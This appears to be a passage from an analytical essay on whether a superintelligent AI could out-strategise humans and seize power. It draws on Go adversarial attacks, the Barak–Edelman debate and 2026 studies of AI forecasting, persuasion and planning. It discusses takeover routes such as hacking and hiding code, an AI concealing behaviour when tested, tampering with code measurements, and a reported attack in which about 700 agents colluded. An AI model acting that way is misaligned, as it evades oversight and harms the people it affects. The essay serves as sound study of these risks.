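*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* attacked networks from 2024 and earlier, and KataGo has kept training since then, so the paper's win rates don't describe the current program. Researchers have also kept working on sturdier programs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational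 Policy Gradient* (2025) studies games where players must cooperate. In these games, an ordinary adversary learns to sabotage play, which doesn't reveal its partner's flaws. The paper's new method rules out sabotage, and it found real weaknesses and produced sturdier players. But it was tested on small games, such as a simplified kitchen from the video game *Overcooked*, and its success there may not carry over to Go.

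In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 through ordinary play, starting each game with a two-stone advantage, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Shin spent months studying KataGo before the match. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones. He said before the match that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible, according to the same outlet's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

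A two-stone handicap is worth about 18 points. In the first game Shin lost that lead after a mistake in one corner. In the second he played a memorised opening sequence of more than 50 moves. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* explains that this settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. This resembles titotal's method of swapping chess pieces to simplify the position. Shin also noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, the same weakness Stockfish showed in odds games.

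Three games are too few to show that two stones is the break-even handicap, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms. Still, Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone start to win by playing well, while Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew about the ring, could give the program nine stones and win. They faced different versions of KataGo, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but knowing the flaw clearly mattered far more than the difference in skill between them.

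### What made the wins possible

The discovery of the ring attack depended on several conditions:

- KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn from a loss.
- The researchers had their own copy and could play as many training games as they could afford.
- A computer searched for the flaw, and people learned it afterwards.
- Losing cost nothing. The adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against strong opponents.

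Developers could meet all of these conditions with a much more capable system if they did so before giving it any power. They would have the weights, so they could freeze a copy, put it in millions of simulated situations and look for the ones where it fails. They might not need a tool as capable as the system under test, since a network one forty-seventh the size of KataGo's was enough. An attack that people develop on a system they control might also work on a related system outside their control.

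People would lose most of these advantages once a superintelligence was acting freely. They would have no guarantee of a second attempt, and the system could change after the first. KataGo's history shows how quickly a known attack can stop working. After Wu added examples of two of the new attacks in February 2024, their win rates against the May network fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. Wu had to make that repair himself, but a system that learned continuously might not need anyone's help. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that update while an attacker is still looking for a weakness, though they didn't test any. A hidden flaw might work only once against such an opponent. That could be enough if it let people shut the system down, but they would have to know about the flaw in advance.

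KataGo plays the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but a superintelligence that recognised a test could conceal its usual behaviour. Even in early testing, people might then find weaknesses that don't exist outside the test. A practice game of Go is also identical to a real one, whereas a simulated conflict leaves out much of the real world, perhaps including the part where the flaw would matter.

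The nine rounds of training fixed every known version of the ring attack but left other versions open, so a superintelligence that patched its known flaws could not be sure it had no others. But people would have to find any remaining flaws before it did, and without a frozen copy to search.

### Average skill and gross errors

A very capable system can still have crude flaws. Go should be an easy place to avoid them, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves and the program trains entirely against an opponent that is trying to beat it. In an idealised form, self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Yet KataGo learned to beat every professional and still couldn't detect a danger that a novice can learn about in a minute. As Tseng and colleagues' transformer grew stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original adversary.

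In Arbital's terms, KataGo was not efficient relative to an amateur who knew about the ring. So excellent average performance is not enough to support Bostrom's assumption that people could not foresee that a superintelligence's plans would fail.

One possible reason is generality. KataGo can't read a paper about its own defeats or reason in words about an unfamiliar shape, as people can. A system that exceeded humans in nearly every kind of thinking would presumably notice the ring too. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But generality has not been enough so far. Tseng and colleagues point out that the language models of 2024, which can discuss almost anything, also failed badly on inputs designed to make them fail.

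Yudkowsky's strict definition of superintelligence rules out nearly all errors like KataGo's. But a strategically superhuman agent only has to be better overall, so it could easily make them. The first AI systems able to take power from people might therefore still have flaws that people could exploit if they found them beforehand.

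## Whether unpredictability limits what superior intelligence can achieve

More training could in principle fix a flaw like KataGo's, but no amount of it would let anyone forecast the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny disturbances change the weather too much. If long-term strategy depends mainly on events this unpredictable, a superintelligence might plan the next decade hardly better than a capable human does. The second premise of the closing-window argument, that machine ability will overtake human ability, would then fail for long-term strategy, the ability that matters most.

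In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that unpredictability limits how much superior intelligence helps with long-term strategy. They expect AI to surpass current human performance in programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science within a few decades, but doubt that it will take control through strategies too intricate for people to follow. They consider their claims more likely true than false, and the views in the essay are closer to Barak's than to Edelman's.

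### Short-term and long-term AI

They sort work by how soon someone can judge the result. People can judge a bridge design, software or a scientific paper on its own merits, but the leaders of companies and countries set strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until the results appear, which may take years.

Short-term AI has only goals that can be judged quickly, though it can act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares. Long-term AI has goals on the scale of taking over the world. It might have to set up many companies to raise money, run successful political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories without anyone noticing.

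Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful long-term AI. But its rivals would be people equipped with short-term AI, rather than humanity as it is today. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They argue that humans would lose control only if long-term AI were so much more useful that anyone restricted to short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage.

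*AI will change the world but won't take it over* goes through Bostrom's list of strategically important tasks. It argues that hacking, technology research and economic productivity are jobs for engineers, scientists and middle managers, and that doing them superbly doesn't put anyone in charge. An AI could help to improve AI, but if performance depends mostly on data and computing power, it couldn't improve without limit just by rewriting its code. The essay also casts doubt on superhuman manipulation, since being smarter than a dog doesn't help much in getting it to give up a bone. A reader of the copy on LessWrong replied that a person is clearly better at this than another dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something else.

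They also think that humans' skill at passing on knowledge arguably matters more than the gap in intelligence between a person and a chimpanzee. On their view, Newton needn't have been cleverer than Archimedes to achieve more, because he had more predecessors to learn from. They compare this to universality in computing, where every kind of computer above a certain threshold can carry out the same computations, limited only by its resources. But universality concerns what a machine can compute eventually, and a civilisation that needed a thousand years to work out a superintelligence's plan would still lose to it.

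### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

In the thought experiment, an AI adviser would simulate the effects of a decision and perhaps recommend a decision. It would explain its recommendation in terms that people can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. People would make the decision and judge the results.

An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy that had no short explanation and showed no measurable progress along the way. Similarly, when a chess program sacrifices its queen because it has a good answer to every possible sequence of replies, the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. A company would have to follow the strategy on trust, and would benefit only if it kept going to the end.

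Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust one, given how much people disagree about whether human chief executives have done well. They can't rule out that an AI might instead have a superhuman intuition it couldn't explain, but they think nothing in the successes of deep learning supports this.

The two roles leave out a plausible middle case. A board might give an AI a little more authority each time its decisions turned out well by ordinary measures, and end up depending on it without ever having agreed to trust it blindly.

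Their case for the adviser also relies on a common pattern in computer science, that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can learn it. This pattern is a good reason to expect that people could check an AI engineer's work. It is a weaker reason to expect that they could check a long-term strategy, which by their definition nobody can assess with confidence in advance.

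### How far ahead anyone can see

They use weather forecasting as a model for the limits of prediction. A sophisticated forecast is much more accurate than a simple one for the next few days, but its errors grow further ahead until it does no better than a rule of thumb such as the seasonal average. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to skip questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between, where effort improves the forecast.

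The standard mathematics of chaotic systems makes the point precise. Suppose a forecaster's initial measurements are off by *E*₀, and the error grows exponentially at rate *k*, so that after time *t* it is *E*₀e^(*kt*). If the forecaster can tolerate an error of at most *a*, the forecast stays useful until:

T = (1/*k*) × ln(*a* / *E*₀)

Suppose errors double every two days, so that their growth rate *k* is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is one hundredth of the tolerable error, the prediction horizon *T* is ln(100)/0.35, or about 13 days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about 20 days, for a horizon of about 33 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only about 20 more.

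How much unpredictability limits a superintelligence depends on how quickly errors double. If they double every two years instead of every two days, the same thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by about 20 years, which is longer than most strategies take. Politics and business have no agreed doubling time, and it surely varies from question to question. Barak and Edelman don't claim that human affairs meet the formal definition of chaos.

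The formula also assumes that the forecaster has a perfect model of the system and lacks only exact measurements. Nobody has a perfect model of an economy, so a superintelligence could gain a lot from understanding the economy better before it reached the formula's limit.

One LessWrong reader pointed out that the essay's argument seems to require that human planners already perform close to the best possible level. Even a "Jupiter brain", an imaginary planet-sized computer, could then hardly do better as a chief executive. But a limit on prediction only puts a ceiling on performance, and people could be far below it.

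Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that the essay misapplies chaos theory. The theory predicts a complete loss of information in systems that stay within fixed bounds and settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they start, but wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time. Barak answered that one can split such a system into a trend, which a simple rule predicts best, and fluctuations, which are just noise in the long run. That is a reasonable answer about forecasting, but an actor that wants a larger share of the growth has to be better than its rivals at acquiring resources. Much of that work is short-term, and it doesn't require forecasting the fluctuations.

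### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman support their case with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, taken from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The average score is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
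| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. But the average chief executive of a large company scores lower than the average doctor and earns three times as much. If scores follow a normal curve, that executive scores higher than about 80% of men, and the doctor higher than about 88%.

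The scores show that a man didn't need an exceptional result to run a large Swedish company. But chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, as they would if cognitive ability mattered more in bigger jobs.

The scores can't show that greater intelligence would be of little use to a leader. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, including cognitive ability, and companies always choose the best person in a thousand. Those chosen would be about 3.37 standard deviations above average in overall suitability, but only 3.37/√16, or 0.84, above average in each trait. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies, even though more cognitive ability always helps in this example.

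A candidate who was average in the other 15 traits could match those executives with a cognitive score 13.5 standard deviations above average. No human scores that high, but a superintelligence might have an equivalent advantage. The example is artificial, and the benefits of intelligence could level off long before that point. The Swedish averages cover only the human range, so they can't show whether the benefits continue beyond it.

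Another problem is that medical schools usually admit students on academic results, so doctors' scores may reflect the entrance requirements more than the demands of the job. Companies may also fail to choose the best available leaders. Barak and Edelman think this is unlikely to explain the scores, because chief executives' high pay gives companies good reason to choose carefully. But high pay may also mean that small differences in a leader's ability are worth a lot of money, which would count against their conclusion. In the LessWrong discussion, Edelman agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

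### Steering instead of forecasting

An AI with a long-term goal might not need a long-term forecast. It could act, see what happened and adjust, just as a captain who can't predict the wind three weeks ahead can still reach port by correcting the ship's course.

In a system where errors double every two days, a planner who sets a course and then does nothing for two weeks ends up 128 times further off than at the start. A planner who measures the error every day and fully corrects it never drifts further than about 1.4 times the measurement error, however long the journey. Measuring a thousand times more accurately makes this drift a thousand times smaller, but it gives a planner who can only forecast just 20 extra days of useful prediction.

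Adjusting a plan as events unfold works only if the planner has enough power to make the corrections, and some mistakes are irreversible. Opponents also adjust their plans, and they may resist the planner's corrections. But an AI that noticed changes and reacted faster than people would have an advantage at this kind of strategy.

Barak's account of good strategy is close to steering. He wrote in the LessWrong discussion that a business may sacrifice profit for growth but has to make measurable progress on something, and that simple rules often beat very complex ones in a chaotic world. Another participant thought that most planning is short-term thinking applied to long-term questions. If so, Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI's greatest advantage will be in short-term work partly undermines their essay's argument.

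### When short tasks are enough

A superintelligence that couldn't outplan people over decades could choose plans that don't depend on doing so. One LessWrong reader suggested that it would make simple short-term plans where it had an advantage, such as breaking into as many computers as possible and hiding its own code on them. A reader on Barak's blog added that an AI needs only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so the authors would have to show that no such strategy exists.

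Barak replied to Kosoy that hacking is a well-specified task. People already catalogue and score security vulnerabilities, and anyone can test whether an attack works. Developers could therefore train short-term AI to hack, and defenders could use that AI too. The essay suggests that such tools might greatly increase the amount of software mathematically proven secure. An AI that was deceptive but no better than people at long-term planning would then be one more power-seeking actor among the many that already exist.

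This depends on the defenders' tools being as good as the attacker's. One reader noted that ChatGPT didn't reliably do what its users wanted, so people might get less out of short-term AI than a long-term AI would. Another worried that people would depend on AI systems to contain other ones, and that the defending systems might join the attackers if they had similar goals.

Barak and Edelman think an AI trained on short-term tasks is unlikely to sacrifice reward on one task to earn more on later ones. For example, a programming AI might get a reward each time its code passes a test. If it later wrote some of its own tests, it could write an easy one, accept a low reward for writing it, and collect high rewards when its code passed. They don't expect it to do this, because its training maximises the reward for each task separately.

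The most detailed reply described how long-term goals could appear anyway. In its example, developers judge an AI's code by how well it runs, and the AI learns to tamper with the measurements. The developers discover this weeks later and train the AI not to do it. The AI might learn to be honest, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that people would eventually discover, which means caring about what happens long after the task ends. The commenter thought this was plausible but far from certain.

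The two kinds of work are also harder to separate than the essay suggests. A second reader on Barak's blog pointed out that science depends on long-term programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Meanwhile, many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. An AI that outdid every human scientist and engineer would probably have learned a good deal about long-term planning.

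### How small edges add up

A small advantage can decide the overall result of many contests, even when luck decides most of them. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of equally important, independent contests. Over ten contests, it wins a majority only about half the time, and ties are common. Over 100, it wins a majority about 82% of the time, and over 1,000, about 99.9% of the time. Casinos make money from roulette in the same way, without predicting individual spins.

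An AI could therefore be very likely to win a long rivalry even with little ability to foresee its outcome. The rivalry might consist of many contests, such as sales, patents, court cases or attempts to break into a computer, each short enough for skill to matter. If the AI's edge in each contest were halved, from a 55% chance of winning to 52.5%, it would need about four times as many contests to be equally likely to win overall.

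Like repeated attempts to beat a stronger player, real contests are seldom independent. They are also seldom equally important, and if one war settles everything, the side with a 55% chance of winning each contest still has only a 55% chance overall. But early wins often bring money or allies that help with the next contest, which would make the edge grow. The same arithmetic would favour people if they and their AI tools had the 55% chance.

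### The essay's premises in 2026

When Barak and Edelman wrote the essay, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. They saw a basic obstacle in rewards that come only after many steps. If a reward comes after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching it is (1 − *q*)^*H*. With *q* at 5%, a learner gets through 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time, so it hardly ever receives a reward to learn from.

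The premise about games is out of date. According to FAR.AI's *AI in 2025*, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became mainstream in 2025 after developers began extensive extra training to improve their reasoning. Much of that training is reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. It may work partly because a model that has already learned from human writing makes far fewer fatal mistakes than one starting from nothing. In the formula, lowering *q* from 5% to 0.1% raises the chance of getting through 100 steps to about 90%.

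In the LessWrong discussion, a reader asked one of the authors whether he was predicting that AI systems in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods. He replied that such systems would work in small steps that people could understand. He said a self-driving car might cross the United States, but he didn't expect anyone to train it by rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles. Developers now do use rewards that depend only on the final answer, though for much shorter tasks.

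The wider distinction between work that people can check quickly and work they can't has held up better. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, from late 2025, describes growing real-world impact, particularly where solutions are easy to verify. It reports success rates below 40% on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. Those rates are too old to describe the systems of October 2026, but the pattern is consistent with the essay.

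Barak now has a connection to OpenAI, though he says on Windows on Theory (2026), the blog that published the essay, that his opinions there don't represent the company. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March post on the same blog, he describes exponential improvement in AI capabilities, including in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR. He thinks progress may be speeding up as developers use AI to build AI.

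His emphasis has changed since 2022. The essay suggested that preventing attacks might work even if AI systems had bad goals, while his own research now focuses on making them follow human intentions. In March he saw no very significant scheming or collusion in current models, which let developers use some models to monitor others. He warned that if this changed, it would be hard even to measure whether models were safe. But in the post he neither repeats nor withdraws the claim that AI will have little advantage in long-term strategy.

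The best remaining support for that claim is that strategy is hard to practice. As the essay points out, a chess program can return to a position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. A developer could have thousands of copies of an AI each run a small business, but testing a ten-year strategy would still take ten years. A simulation would be faster, but it would have the same limits on prediction. Human strategists also get little practice, since a chief executive can try only a few ten-year strategies in a career.

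## How people and AI systems compare at strategic judgement today

Researchers can test many of the abilities behind long-term strategy in a few weeks, and several teams have recently set people and AI systems the same tasks. The tasks fall roughly under the three skills that Weinstein-Raun attributes to strategically superhuman agents: predicting people and groups, influencing them, and planning over years. AI systems have matched or beaten strong human opponents at parts of prediction and influence. There is less evidence on long-term planning, and most of it favours people.

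### Ranking new ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, on 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The projects were still raising money, so nobody could know the results yet, and all of them had launched after the models' training data ended.

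GPT-5 condensed each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out how much the project had raised so far. Each model then read the summaries two at a time and chose the project it expected to raise more. It saw every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and its ranking depended on how often it chose each project. A group of 346 managers, recruited online, split the same comparisons. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without AI.

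The researchers scored each ranking by Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. If *d* is the difference between a project's predicted place and its actual place, and there are *n* projects with no ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1 and a random one averages 0. For example, a forecaster who ranks four projects and swaps only the top two has rank differences of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The table uses the same formula to show how many places off a project's rank typically is (the root-mean-square error) when there are 30 projects.

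| Who ranked the projects | ρ | Typical error in places | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money in own top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 11 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 12 | 50% | 19% |

Each manager saw only a few pairs, so the managers have a single score. The human range of 0.04 to 0.45 therefore comes from individual investors.

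The paper is a preprint marked as a draft, and it gives the best investor's accuracy on pairs as roughly 60% in the introduction but 67% in the results. The gap between Gemini and that investor narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.063), and comparing the best of about 20 models with the best of three investors favours the models. But several models scored above 0.60, and Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). Gemini and the GPT-5 models were also among the strongest in a second sample of 26 projects, though no people were tested on that sample.

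The managers' last column shows that the measure can mislead. They ranked the whole list badly but were good at spotting the big successes. The top five projects raised nearly nine tenths of all the money, so an investor would probably prefer the managers' list to the best investor's. The researchers also combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, but the result scored 0.67, worse than Gemini alone.

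Ranking ventures doesn't test most of strategy. The results arrived within weeks, and the forecasters couldn't change them. No rival reacted to their choices, and they didn't have to find the opportunities or make any of them succeed. They also worked from tidy AI-written summaries, whereas a real investor could question the founders. In Barak and Edelman's terms, this is short-term work, where they expected AI to do well.

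### Forecasting world events

Forecasting contests cover a much wider range of events. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, that attracts hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 20 August, when a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621. De Neufville works with a company that enters an AI, so he isn't neutral, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

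One cup is weak evidence that AI forecasts better than people, since luck affects who comes first among hundreds of entrants. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. In summer 2026, the same season as the cup, the ten professionals beat the ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That is practically a tie, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good.

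AI forecasting bots nearly caught up with professional forecasters in about a year. On a scale where zero means equal, the bots' average score against the professionals was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 by spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking, and a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten. The best AI forecasters are therefore about level with expert humans, but ordinary bots are still worse.

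Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a test with two kinds of question. Some are about data series such as economic figures, where looking up a lot of numbers helps. The others come from prediction markets and are often about one-off events that need more judgement. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and Cassi's ranked above them on the market questions. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

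Companies usually build these systems by putting a general model inside a "scaffold", which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes as a program that leads the model through a long research process. They can also have a bot practise in a way that no human can. Hindustan Times explains that they give it only the information available before some past event, let it forecast, change its instructions and run it again. The bot thus gets some of the practice that strategists lack. This method works for forecasts because they didn't affect the event, but not for negotiations, where the other side would have responded differently to a different offer.

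In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. Both groups presumably had much the same information, so the superforecasters must have made better use of it, and ordinary human forecasts are well short of the limit of what can be predicted. But an AI that only equals superforecasters hasn't shown that anyone can predict events further ahead than they do.

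Some developers have made money from their forecasts. One of the people behind Preseen, the company de Neufville works with, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch, another company, had made 6% on $100,000 since June. But the first return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and people hear about the traders who win. Markets would be a good test if companies published all their trades, including the losing ones.

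Contest questions test part of Weinstein-Raun's first skill, such as predicting whether a government will pass a law, but someone else writes them, each with a clear answer and a closing date. A strategist has to work out which questions matter and predict how an opponent will respond to the strategist's own moves.

### Persuasion

AI's clearest lead so far is in social skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. A comparison group chatted about something non-political instead.

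Prizes of up to £1,000 for the best persuaders in most groups gave the human participants good reason to try hard. The "selected" members of the public had got through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The canvassers worked for a fundraising company and had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

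| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. Across the experiments with the public and the debaters, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

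People matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

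This suggests that the AI's advantage came from being able to make many more arguments than the debaters, not better ones. Speed and volume still count as a thinking advantage, and an AI outside an experiment doesn't have to type slowly. The result resembles the odds games in chess, where people did much better against Leela when they had more time. People could defend against this advantage by, for example, making decisions only after a delay or in a spoken meeting with a limited agenda. Nobody has tested whether that would work against an AI that expected it.

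The effects had mostly faded when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that needed loyal supporters for years would have to keep talking to them. But some goals need only one decision, such as making a payment or sharing a password. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more.

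Hackenburg and colleagues point out that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that their participants were talking to strangers. The experiments did not test the rest of Weinstein-Raun's social skill, which includes delegating work and building coalitions and depends heavily on relationships. The participants also lacked the strong reasons to resist that someone guarding an AI system would have. AI agents can cooperate with one another without permission. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 when they took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

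### Running a simulated company

A strategist also has to commit resources before the results are known. To test this, Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established battery and the rest from a new technology, the supercapacitor.

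Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget between the two products. In the version used for the main test, the budget can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery. By then the supercapacitor can be close to rapid growth, but only if the player has already funded it through several years of little return. The company declines if the player neglects the supercapacitor, and runs short of cash if the player spends too much on it too early. The game ends early for anyone who loses money three years in a row or badly misses the sales forecast.

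When the researchers asked six models how to win the game Back Bay Battery, four gave answers that matched published teaching materials. To keep the models from relying on what they had learned about the game in training, the researchers renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six could give useful advice about the renamed version.

Each run's score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. The baseline was the average score of 249 MBA students on their first attempt. Several models released by early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, beat that average. But leading models from the middle and end of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below it, even though they were better at science questions and most other tests.

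The newer models made good profits from the old battery but invested little in its replacement. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on the new technology because of its long lead times and poor fit with the current market. The sparrows in Bostrom's fable made a similar mistake when they put off learning to tame owls.

This may not have been bad strategy. The instructions didn't tell the models whether to aim for profit or growth, and the simulation ends after eight years, so a player who cares only about profit has little reason to invest in later years. To test this, Allen and McDonald told the models to concentrate on the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, and still did worse than the best older models had done without that instruction. Given the same instruction, the older models overspent on the new technology and lost their jobs early. So the newer models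 did poorly partly because they carried out a growth strategy badly, not only because of the goal they chose.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Kickstarter ventures most accurately, with GPT-5 close behind. The same models ran a simulated company worse than the average business student. Predicting which venture will succeed and deciding when to sacrifice current profit for a future product seem to be separate abilities, at least in these models.

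The comparison with students is rough. They played at home, and their course had prepared them for this dilemma. Average students are also a much lower standard than the executives and generals in Weinstein-Raun's definition. The newest models in the study date from December 2025, and several generations have followed, so the decline may not have continued. The study is still good evidence that strategic ability does not automatically rise with scores on other tests.

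### Longer projects

METR's task time horizon measures the length of task an AI can finish alone, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and records how often a model completes each one. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve falls to 50%. The AI may finish a task of that length in a fraction of the time a person needs.

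The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires more reliability. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time a task gets twice as long, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning its success rate dropped to half on tasks of about that length. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested the following month. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its current set has too few longer tasks. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours might look much like one with a horizon of 60.

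Even 12 hours is well under 1% of a working year, and the tasks have clear instructions and an answer that METR can check. METR's measure therefore doesn't show whether a model can pursue a goal for years while people try to stop it.

Open-ended research is closer to that kind of work, and the results are less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on one of the questions. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can finish every technical step without producing research that experts accept.

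Agents also still need human help on shorter tasks. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. An AI trying to take power couldn't count on such help unless it persuaded people to provide it.

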